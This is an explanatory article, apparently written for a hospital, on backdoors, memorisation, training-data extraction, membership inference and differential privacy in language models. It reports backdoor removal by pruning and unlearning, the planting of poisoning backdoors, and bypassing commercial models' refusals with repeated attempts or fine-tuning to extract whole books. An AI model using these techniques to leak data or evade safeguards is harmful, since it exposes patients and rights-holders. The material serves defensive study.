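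If a backdoor occupied a small part of the network, defenders could cut it out without knowing the trigger. Hughes and colleagues tested this by *pruning*, or deleting parts of the network. Deleting half of the attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) lowered the success rate of backdoors meant to prevent refusals from about 21% to 10%, but also cut the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For backdoors that made answers negative, pruning 90% of the network raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to chance.

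Removing the part of a model that responds to a trigger may not disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied language-switching backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

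### What a buyer can do

If the hospital only rents a model through a chat window, it can't use any of the four controls, but it can test the model's behaviour and ask which controls the vendor applied. If it has a copy of the weights, it can scan and retrain the model, but only the developer can filter the pretraining data or watch the loss during pretraining. When the hospital trains the model on its own letters, it can filter those letters and watch the loss itself.

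Goldwasser and colleagues discuss two further options. The first is for the trainer to prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the buyer could supply, for example. Producing the proof takes the trainer much more work than training alone. This option suits a company that only rents out computers. When the buyer also relies on the company's expertise, there may be no agreed algorithm to check.

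The second is to add random noise to each input and combine the model's answers, so that a slight alteration no longer decides the outcome. A buyer can do this alone, but must know roughly how large the alterations are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this method for classifiers with numerical inputs. The hospital can't add noise to a discharge letter in the same way without risking a change in its meaning.

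If a scan finds a working trigger, the hospital can train the model to unlearn it. In experiments by Bouger and colleagues, 20 training steps were more than enough for a known trigger. But whoever planted one backdoor may have planted others with triggers of a different form, and removing the first gives little evidence about whether others remain. Unless the model is very hard to replace, the hospital would do better to get one from another source.

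## What models memorise and what can be extracted from them

Attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model. If the hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters, a user might later get the model to write out part of a real patient's letter. Unlike poisoning, this attack requires no influence over the training, and the ability to send queries may be enough.

### Memorised, extractable or predictable

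If the model drafts the sentence "The patient went home in a stable condition" and the same sentence occurs in the training letters, nothing has leaked. The sentence is merely *predictable*, because any model trained on enough discharge letters would write it. Researchers recognise a sequence as *memorised* when the model gives it a higher probability than predictability alone would explain. *Training-data extraction* means recovering memorised text from the model's outputs, so a model can have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

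An owner who overlooks that possibility might reason like this before sharing a model:

1. If the model has memorised a letter, testers who ask for it often enough will get it.
2. The testers asked thousands of times and got only predictable sentences.
3. So the model has memorised no letters, and the hospital can safely share the weights.

The first premise can fail in two ways. The letter may be far more probable than one that wasn't in the training data, yet still too improbable ever to appear in the model's output. Or later training may have stopped the model from producing text that is still in its weights.

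### The probability of a passage

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it writes a whole passage is a product. For a passage of L tokens y₁ to y_L,

P(passage) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(y_L | y₁, …, y_(L−1))

where every factor also depends on the prompt. In terms of the loss, the passage's probability is e raised to minus the total over its tokens. Small improvements therefore add up quickly. If training lowers the average loss on a 50-token passage by just 0.1, the passage becomes about 150 times as likely.

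If a single attempt produces the passage with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With p = 10⁻²¹, the chance after a thousand attempts is 10⁻¹⁸. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) calculates that reaching a 95% chance at this lower p would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

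If a model gives a 50-token passage a probability of 10⁻²¹, the geometric mean probability per token is 0.38. (For a passage probability of 0.001, it is 0.87.) A model that gave equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens would give the passage a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰, so 10⁻²¹ is far above chance. Whether 0.38 per token is a sign of memorisation depends on how well the model predicts similar text that was not in its training data.

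### Comparison with unseen text

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a test. It needs *controls* in the statistical sense, which are passages with the same kind of source, length and format as the suspected ones that were not in the training data. The researchers score all passages in the same way, for example by their probability after the 50 tokens that precede them. They then set the threshold to give an acceptable false-positive rate. With 999 controls and a rate of 1%, a passage counts as memorised only if it scores above the tenth-highest control. An unseen passage of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten.

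They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training corpus. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the corpus and 5,000 from entries written after the corpus closed, gave the model the start of each, and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the real text exactly. For continuations of 10 tokens, the match rate was 7.54% for text in the corpus and 1.84% for the later text, which is the false-positive rate. About 24% of the apparent extraction would therefore be expected even from unseen text. The comparison estimates roughly how many matches were false positives but can't identify which ones.

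For continuations of 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single control, which turned out to have a near-copy in the training data. Longer passages produce fewer matches, but those matches are better evidence of memorisation. When the team scored passages by probability, held the false-positive rate near 0.1% and subtracted the expected false positives, they found memorisation in 2.64% of the 50-token continuations but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

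Controls also reveal when a model's output comes from the prompt rather than from memorised text. In an earlier method, researchers searched for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen quotation, and counted success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues repeated this on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then succeeded equally well with something a basketball player said in 2026, years after the model's training. The method therefore can't show that the model memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

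The test guards only against false positives. A passage below the threshold may still be in the weights, and another prompt might reveal it.

### Memorised but out of reach

To study whole books, the team took four from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and compared each with a book that the same author published after the model's training. They removed quotations from older works from the later books, such as the lines of Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel. Each threshold was the highest probability that the model gave to any remaining 50-token passage of the later book. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

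By this standard, Llama had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. One later book is a weak basis for a threshold, and this version of the test has no guaranteed false-positive rate. But when the researchers required probabilities 100,000 times as high, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still counted as memorised, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold.

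Much less of the book is likely to appear in practice. Passages with a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts made up 12.3% of it, or 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ. Even if the testers in the hospital's argument asked for a passage 100,000 times and never saw it, the model could still have memorised it.

How much memorised text can be extracted also depends on the attacker's access. Someone who holds the weights can calculate a passage's probability without waiting for the model to generate it. They can also search systematically for likely continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) describes earlier work that reproduced almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B in this way. A test through the chat window is therefore weak evidence of what someone with the weights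 could recover.

### Repetition, dilution and order

It is hard to tell why an existing model memorised a particular text. A famous sentence, for example, may be easy to predict and also occur thousands of times in the corpus. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by inserting texts into the training data. The study trained eight models, one for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters), amount of training data (100 or 500 billion tokens), and presence or absence of the inserted texts.

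The inserted texts included book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. The team randomly assigned each one a number of copies, from 0 to 256, and removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus to keep the counts accurate. Texts with 0 copies served as controls. The copies totalled about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

More copies of a biography in the training data led to more memorisation. With 16 copies in the training data of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, an attacker who knew most of the biography could infer the missing details with almost 100% accuracy. An attacker who knew only the person's name was much less accurate.

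With the same number of copies but more clean data, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly all the tests than the one trained on 100 billion. The larger corpus does not reduce how often the model trains on a text, but it adds more training on other text between the copies. At a given number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller one. Each combination of model and corpus size had only one training run, but each run contained a great many randomly assigned texts.

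To test the effect of order, the team trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the texts only during a particular half or quarter of training. When the copies came in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them. Checkpoints saved during training indicated that the model had learned the texts and then forgotten them. When the copies came in the last quarter, the final model memorised more than a model trained with copies throughout.

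Whether a passage counts as "forgotten" here depends on the test. After training on 4 copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model already had measurably lower loss on it than on unseen passages, but a difference in exact reproduction appeared only at 16 copies. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what the models have memorised.

### Memorisation early in training

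Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, seem to contradict the finding on order. They studied Pythia models of several sizes, using sequences whose next 32 tokens the finished model can correctly produce from the first 32. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on these sequences diverged from the loss on comparison sequences within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model predicted over 80% of their tokens correctly, almost twice the rate for the comparison sequences. The researchers conclude that later training mostly refines and maintains memories that formed early.

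Placing sensitive text early would be bad advice if memories form early and last. But Eichin and colleagues studied only sequences that the finished model had memorised, so their sample excludes anything the model learned early and later forgot. Many of these sequences also had more than five copies in the corpus, and copies scattered through the data would have kept reinforcing them. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the copies stopped after the first quarter. Both results can be true if models memorise easily from early on but retain most memories only with reinforcement.

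A calculation by Eichin and colleagues supports this account. They compared gradients much as in the formula for a backdoor's decay, where a negative inner product meant that a step on clean data weakened the backdoor. Among memorised sequences, training on other data weakened the memory of those with more than five copies, so the model needed further copies to restore it. It had almost no effect on those with five copies or fewer, which seem to be the rare texts that persist because little else disturbs them. The evidence is limited, since each group contained only 32 sequences and the team estimated the updates at saved checkpoints without the original optimiser's records.

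The earlier studies that Biderman and colleagues review on this question also have mixed results. The first experiments on Pythia found that order had no effect, but later ones with better methods found that models memorise late data more readily. Other studies report that models absorb text best when 10–20% of training is complete, that they forget early data unless they see it again, and that memorisation rises sharply at the end of training. Biderman and colleagues note that no theory yet combines these effects, and that nobody can reliably predict which sequences a large model will memorise. They also caution that many sequences that models seem to have memorised from a single copy follow a template, and that the models are reconstructing them.

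### Learning rate and rare records

The hospital fine-tunes on a small set of letters, usually several times over, so results from pretraining may not carry over. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, studied this situation with student essays, invented job applications and medical cases. They split each dataset in half at random and trained one model on each half. For a token in the first half, their measure is

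log p(token, model trained on this half) − log p(token, model trained on the other half)

Anything a model can learn from either half, such as the format of a phone number, raises both terms and cancels out. A particular person's number occurs in only one half, so a large difference means the model has stored it.

Models memorised more at higher learning rates, even among runs with the same training loss. The researchers say they can't explain this, though larger steps might leave more of each example in the weights. Memorisation also kept growing after the validation loss (the loss on held-out data) reached its minimum, up to about ten times the number of epochs needed to reach it. Models memorised more of each record when the dataset was smaller, which agrees with the dilution that Wei and colleagues found.

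The two studies reached different results on model size. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues stopped training at the lowest validation loss, larger models did not consistently memorise more. On the essays, the largest model memorised most when all sizes had the same learning rate and least when its rate was lower. The learning rate and the stopping rule can therefore hide or reverse an effect of size. Neither study's result refutes the other's, since one concerns fine-tuning and the other pretraining.

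The team also found a case in fine-tuning where extra data increased memorisation. They trained a model on 20 job applications, each with a random four-digit number that the model could learn only by memorising it. With these 20 alone, validation loss was lowest after one epoch. When the 20 were part of a set of 2,000 mostly ordinary applications, validation loss kept improving for several more epochs, so the model saw the secret numbers more times and memorised them far more strongly. Wei and colleagues had kept the number of exposures fixed, but here it rose because training continued until validation loss stopped improving.

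The hospital could have the same problem. If it adds 90,000 routine letters and trains until the validation loss stops falling, the model may train more on the few letters about rare diseases than it did before. The validation curve would still look healthy because most of the validation letters are routine.

### Why dilution may not stop a backdoor

Wei and colleagues found that more clean data weakens a model's memory of a passage, while Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a simple backdoor stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. The experiments differ in several ways, and the last two rows of the table are inferences about them that nobody has tested directly.

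| | Memorised passage | Simple backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the clean data | Fivefold | About twentyfold |
| Model size | The same for both amounts of data | Grew with the data, except for a fourfold range at two sizes |
| Copies | Identical texts | Different documents with the same trigger |
| Measure | Gradual changes in loss or accuracy | Whether the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50 |
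| What the model must store | A specific choice at every token | One response to one trigger |
| What competes with it | Texts that start similarly and continue differently | Nothing directly, if the trigger occurs nowhere else |

Part of the contrast may come from what the researchers held fixed. In the main backdoor experiment, model size increased along with corpus size and could have offset its effect. The runs with a fixed model size only partly rule this out. A pass-or-fail measure can also miss a gradual weakening. Because the tests used 100, 250 and 500 documents, the number needed could have doubled undetected.

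The amount of information to be stored is probably more important. Suppose that a model which has never seen a particular 50-token passage gives each token a probability of 5%. The whole passage then has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵. Raising this to 0.001 takes a factor of 10⁶², or about 206 doublings, so the weights must hold roughly 206 bits of information about the passage. Suppose instead that a backdoor raises the chance of answering in German from one in a million to near certainty. That takes about 20 bits, because the model has already learned German from clean data and only has to learn when to use it. These figures are invented, but the difference would be large for any realistic ones.

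If this is right, a backdoor that requires the model to learn an exact string should be harder to plant than one that switches its language. In the experiments on agents, the model had to learn a command containing the attacker's own address, and no backdoor from the 250 documents remained after post-training. This result is consistent with the explanation, although post-training and the shorter documents could also account for it.

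Competition from other text is a less certain explanation. Many sentences begin like a passage from a novel but continue differently, and training on them lowers the probability of the memorised continuation, whereas no other text begins with a unique trigger. But some of the inserted biographies began with names that must have been almost as rare as a trigger, and dilution weakened nearly everything that Wei and colleagues tested. Researchers could settle the matter by inserting passages and backdoors into the same corpora, with equal numbers of copies and one model size, and measuring both on a graded scale. Until then, a developer has no reason to expect that a corpus large enough to protect a private passage will also protect against poisoning.

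### Books from commercial models

The probabilities above come from open models, whose weights anyone can examine. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models through their ordinary query interfaces in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short passage from the start of a book and measured how much of the rest the model produced.

Their score is the share of the book's words that appear in the output in the right order, in nearly exact blocks of at least 100 words. The developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers could not confirm directly that the books were in it. Blocks this long are still strong evidence that they were, because on Wikipedia, continuations of only 50 tokens had almost no false positives, and 100 words are well over 100 tokens.

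| Model | Share of the first *Harry Potter* book recovered | Attempts needed to get past a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Each figure comes from a single run with settings the researchers chose to suit that model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they leak. The book is also not typical. The researchers mostly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well, yet most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. However, they recovered nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

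All four models date from 2025, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product by the end of November 2025. The results still show that commercial safeguards have failed to prevent the extraction of whole books. It is less clear whether discharge letters could be extracted, because a bestseller may have thousands of copies and excerpts on the web, while a discharge letter normally has only one copy.

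### What fine-tuning brings back

When a model refuses to reproduce a text, post-training may have removed the text from the model or only suppressed its output. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They tested the models on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

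Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of a test book. The longest exact passages from the fine-tuned models exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels led models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect on the one book tested that way, while computer-generated stories had much less effect. The test books were not in the fine-tuning data, so passages this long must already have been in the weights, and post-training had hidden them.

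The study's headline claim, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker. The measure behind it counts every word of the book that falls in a match of at least five consecutive words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. In Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, the lead researcher of the matched-comparison study calls this measurement procedure invalid and raises three main objections:

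- Five words are too few. The usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.
- The prompt contained a summary half as long as the excerpt, with its names and events in the same order. A capable model could reassemble short phrases from that. The study excluded phrases that appeared word for word in the summary, but not rearranged ones.
- There was no comparison with books published after the models' training. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer-generated stories, it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest exact passage had only 18 words.

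Figures in Liu and colleagues' own paper support the first objection. In the tests on unrelated authors, matches of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the covered words, and spans of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. Average coverage was 48.5%, so the long spans amount to roughly 3% of a typical test book. Individual books vary widely, however, and GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in spans of at least 50 words.

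The paper also reports two controls for chance, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with the outputs for those unrelated books. Coverage by chance was well below the main results. But a summary of one book doesn't reveal the wording of another, so these controls don't address the second objection.

Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine and finds it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of memorised text, so the dispute is about how much text comes back. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-405B, for which Meta published the weights from before and after instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). Before instruction tuning, the model reached 92% coverage and reproduced up to 2,680 consecutive words. Afterwards, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it back up to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The same doubts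 apply to these percentages, but a match of 2,680 consecutive words can't be a coincidence.

The method is a clumsy attack. The attacker needs a copy of the book to produce the summaries, and an outsider who wants to learn the contents of a patient's letter would not have the letter to summarise. The output is also a jumble of fragments, and Cooper estimates that generating it cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 per book. The finding matters more for the hospital's argument about sharing the weights, because anyone who receives them can fine-tune the model until it reproduces memorised text.

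### Deduplication and ordering

*Deduplication* removes repeated text before training. Wei and colleagues assigned the number of copies at random, so their experiment is good evidence that fewer copies mean less memorisation, although they did not test deduplication itself. Deduplication should work best against accidental repetition, such as a web page that occurs hundreds of times in a crawl.

Deduplication works less well when the same fact appears in different words. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies, and attackers could still recover personal details. When the data contained many versions, an attacker who knew only a person's name did better against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than against the one trained on exact copies. A patient with 16 hospital stays would have 16 different letters with the same address and diagnosis, and a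 program that removes duplicate documents would keep them all. Training for several epochs also brings back the repetition that deduplication removed.

Placing sensitive text early in pretraining looked effective in the models with 1 billion parameters. But it requires the developer to know which texts are sensitive, and a developer who knows that would be safer leaving them out. The experiment also did not show whether fine-tuning could revive the forgotten texts. This control is of little use to the hospital, because its letters come at the end of training by design.

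The hospital has more to gain from adjusting its own training settings. It can use the lowest learning rate that gives good drafts and stop at the lowest validation loss. Both measures reduced memorisation in experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, but neither eliminated it. The researchers brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model, with little loss in performance, by adding a penalty on tokens that the model predicted much better than a model trained on the other half of the data did. They have not tested the penalty against an attacker who adapts to it.

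### Refusal training and output filters

Refusal training can make extraction harder for someone who can only send queries, but how much harder varied widely among the four commercial models. It provides little protection against someone who can fine-tune the model, because the memorised text remains in the weights.

An *output filter* checks a model's answer against a list of protected texts before the user sees it. Gemini 2.5 Pro has one, and in Liu and colleagues' tests it often returned an empty answer with the title of the matched book. But the filter missed a lot. The researchers still recovered 41.6% of *Sapiens*, one of the books that triggered it, in spans of at least 50 words.

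The hospital could build such a filter, since it holds all the letters. The filter would have to allow details about the patient whose letter the doctor is drafting and block details about all other patients. Exact matching would miss a diagnosis worded differently from the original letter. The filter should not explain why it has blocked an answer, because a message identifying the matching letter would confirm to the user that the letter exists. Like the filter for patients' names, it would protect only the hospital's own service.

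## Membership inference, training noise and differential privacy

*Membership inference* is the attempt to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. An attacker may be able to tell that a patient's letter was used to train the hospital's model even if nobody can make the model write the letter out. The attacker starts with the record, or a close guess at its text, examines the model and answers "member" or "non-member".

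Membership inference harms a patient only if it reveals something the attacker didn't already know. Someone who holds a complete discharge letter knows that the patient was in the hospital, so they learn little from finding out that the hospital also trained on the letter. But if the hospital had trained only on patients who later developed dementia, membership would reveal a diagnosis that isn't in the letter. An attacker can also test guesses by writing several versions of a letter with different diagnoses and checking which one was probably in the training data.

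*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of data leakage. An attacker who recovers a record from a model also learns that the model was trained on it, so limiting membership inference limits the more serious attacks too. But membership inference is not the most pressing privacy problem for most users. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that researchers focus on training data while larger harms come from other sources, such as what providers do with stored conversations.

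### Error rates

A membership inference attack gives each record a score and labels it a member if the score is above some threshold. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. A higher threshold lowers both. The *AUC* (area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

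A low AUC can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack identifies 5% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, which looks harmless even though one member in 20 is fully exposed. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore argues for reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Most earlier attacks did poorly by that measure.

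### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest attack answers "member" whenever the model's loss on a record is low. It mostly finds records that are merely predictable. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, avoids this by comparing each record only with itself:

1. Collect data similar to the target model's training data, and draw many random training sets from it. About half of them include the record in question.
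2. Train a *reference model* on each set, with the same architecture and method as the target.
3. Measure the record's loss in every reference model. This gives one distribution of losses for models trained with the record (IN) and another for models trained without it (OUT).
4. Fit a normal distribution to each group. For classifiers, as *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) explains, the attack first converts the model's confidence p to log(p/(1 − p)), which makes the distributions approximately normal.
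5. Measure the record's loss in the target model, and divide its probability density under IN by its density under OUT. Answer "member" if the ratio exceeds a threshold chosen for the desired FPR.

Suppose that a letter's loss averages 2.0 in the OUT models and 1.9 in the IN models, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. If the target model's loss is 1.85, the likelihood ratio is e^((0.15² − 0.05²)/(2 × 0.1²)) = e, so this loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the letter was in the training data as if it was not. To keep the FPR at 1%, the attacker must answer "member" only when the loss is below 1.77, which identifies 9% of the cases in which the letter was in the training data. The AUC is 0.76. An attack with a fairly high AUC may therefore miss nearly all members at an FPR low enough to support an accusation.

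By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) cites, no test on the same measurement has a higher TPR than the likelihood-ratio test at the same FPR. The lemma applies when the attacker knows both distributions exactly, but LiRA estimates them from a limited number of models. According to *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), the attacker also needs to know the data distribution, the training algorithm and the architecture. For a language model, the attacker also needs token probabilities, which a chat window doesn't usually show.

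### Pretraining leaves a weak signal

Training hundreds of reference models takes a lot of compute, so for years researchers tried only weak attacks on large language models, and these often did no better than guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models gave too little signal to detect. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They used 128 reference models for each attack because doubling that number barely helped.

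When the models trained for one epoch on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, the attack beat chance, but its AUC was at most 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and was as low as 0.547 for one with 489 million. AUC did not rise or fall steadily with model size. When the dataset size was fixed, larger models were more vulnerable to the attack.

Repetition made a larger difference. A model with 44 million parameters gave an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data. When the team instead trained it for two passes over half the data, keeping the total number of tokens the same, the AUC was 0.744. The AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten epochs. Records used late in training were more exposed than early ones, and longer records tended to be more exposed.

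The attack's success did not correlate with training-data extraction. Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores in one model, 713 were members. An attacker would still have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the easiest of these. A slight drop in a passage's loss is enough for membership inference but not for extraction.

### One document in OLMo 2

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested the attack on the real training recipe of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which also released its data order. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, replacing a small part of the data with their own documents. These came from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, with one document from each pair chosen at random for inclusion. AI2's original run saw the same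 data in the same order apart from the replacements, so it served as an almost ideal reference model.

For documents that were new to the model and shown to it only once, the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The effect is real but small, at 0.022 of loss per token. The AUC was 0.767, but at a 1% FPR the attack identified only 3.8% of members. A statistic that accounts for the noise in each document's score identified 8.8%. If one candidate document in 500 is a member, close to the share of training passages that the team replaced, fewer than 1% of the documents that the basic attack flags are members.

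Detection rates again varied widely around the average. The basic attack, with a separate threshold for each type of document, detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Having eight copies of a paper in the training data raised its detection rate to about 79%, though that figure is based on around 100 pairs. Showing that someone used a collection is also much easier than showing that they used a single document. A test needed only 13 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the use of a collection, given comparable documents that were not in the training data.

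Those comparable documents are essential because training on scientific papers also made similar papers that the team had never inserted more likely. The gain was 0.042 per token, compared with a membership effect of 0.023 for papers. When the team compared 13 papers absent from the data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials. A publisher trying to prove that a company trained on its articles could easily make the same mistake.

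The timing result looks different from that of Hayes and colleagues. At the end of the run, early and late documents were about equally detectable. Checkpoint measurements show that documents from the first 4,000 steps had lost at least 79% of their peak effect, but that peak had been higher because the learning rate was higher then. The higher peak and the later loss happened to cancel out under this schedule. After post-training, the model kept 89% of the average effect, although the AUC fell to about 0.70.

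### Fine-tuning on private records

Small private datasets are far more exposed to membership inference than web text. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia models on dialogues, German Wikipedia pages, books, program code and emails. An attacker with a reference model fine-tuned in the same way on a different part of the same data achieved an average AUC of 0.98 for data unlike the pretraining corpus and 1.00 for data like it. An attacker with only the public base model as a reference still reached 0.88 and 0.97.

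A hospital fine-tuning for several epochs on a few thousand letters should therefore assume that a well-equipped attacker can tell which letters it used. The hospital can check for this risk with little computation by dividing the average loss on held-out letters by the average loss on the training letters. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that this ratio is closely related to the attack's success. But because the ratio uses averages over many letters, it could be low even if a few unusual letters were badly exposed.

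Membership scores are also a poor guide to which records a model would reproduce word for word. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, then prompted the models with the text before each address or number. One strong membership score had an AUC of only 0.54 for predicting which of them the model would produce. The hospital would have to test for extraction separately.

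### Whether random training already protects records

Training is random even when nobody adds noise for privacy, and it is tempting to count this as a control:

1. The initial weights and the order of the batches are random, so the same data give a different model each time.
2. One record changes the model less than this randomness does.
3. An attacker therefore can't tell a record's effect from chance.
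4. So every record has some protection without any special measures.

The first premise is true, and the second holds for many records. Hayes and colleagues found that the attack's decision on a typical member was close to random and could change with the random seed.

In OLMo 2, however, the second premise fails even on average. Two of AI2's runs with different seeds differed on the same unseen document by a standard deviation of only 0.0075 per token, about a third of the average effect of membership. When Banaei and colleagues replaced their ideal reference with a run that had used a different data order, the AUC fell only from 0.767 to 0.745, so the attack kept 92% of its advantage over guessing. Differences between documents limited the attack far more than the seed did. Both runs continued from the same pretrained checkpoint, so this tests the effect of data order but not of random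 initial weights. The new reference also used AI2's exact data, which an outsider might not be able to reconstruct.

Even if the premise held for the average record, it would not support the conclusion about *every* record. In the LiRA example above, training on the letter lowered its loss by one standard deviation, and the attacker caught 9% of cases at a 1% FPR. Training on a letter about a very rare disease might lower its loss by five standard deviations, and the attacker would then catch 99.6% of cases at the same FPR.

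In the two-weight model, random order does not protect record A. Only A moves the rare word's weight, which ends at 1 if A is in the data and at 0 if it isn't, wherever the shuffle puts A. An attacker who can read that weight can therefore always tell whether A was in the data. Random initial weights would obscure the difference only as much as the initial values vary. To protect a record like A, the trainer has to limit how far the record can move any weight and add noise even to weights that no other record uses.

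### What differential privacy guarantees

*Differential privacy* sets a limit that holds for every record. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing a record hardly changes the chance of any outcome. The number δ allows for a very small probability that this limit fails.

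The limit on membership inference follows directly. Take S to be all the models for which an attacker would answer "member", D the dataset with the record and D′ the one without it. The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR for this record, and the one on the right is its FPR:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε = 2 and an FPR of 1%, the TPR can't exceed about 7.4%. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit on the TPR, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − FPR − δ), which matters when ε is large. The table gives the lower of the two limits and omits δ because it is normally tiny.

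| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% | 0.99 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

These limits apply to any attacker, including one who has the weights and knows every other record in the training set. Fine-tuning the finished model or querying it repeatedly can't help an attacker exceed them, because both use only the output of M. But at ε = 8, a common choice in practice, the guarantee permits an almost perfect attack. Marek and colleagues' attack reached an average AUC of only 0.73 to 0.78 at that setting, but that result doesn't limit what a better attack could achieve.

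### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train with this guarantee is *DP-SGD*, which changes the gradient step as follows:

1. Build each batch by including every record independently with the same small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
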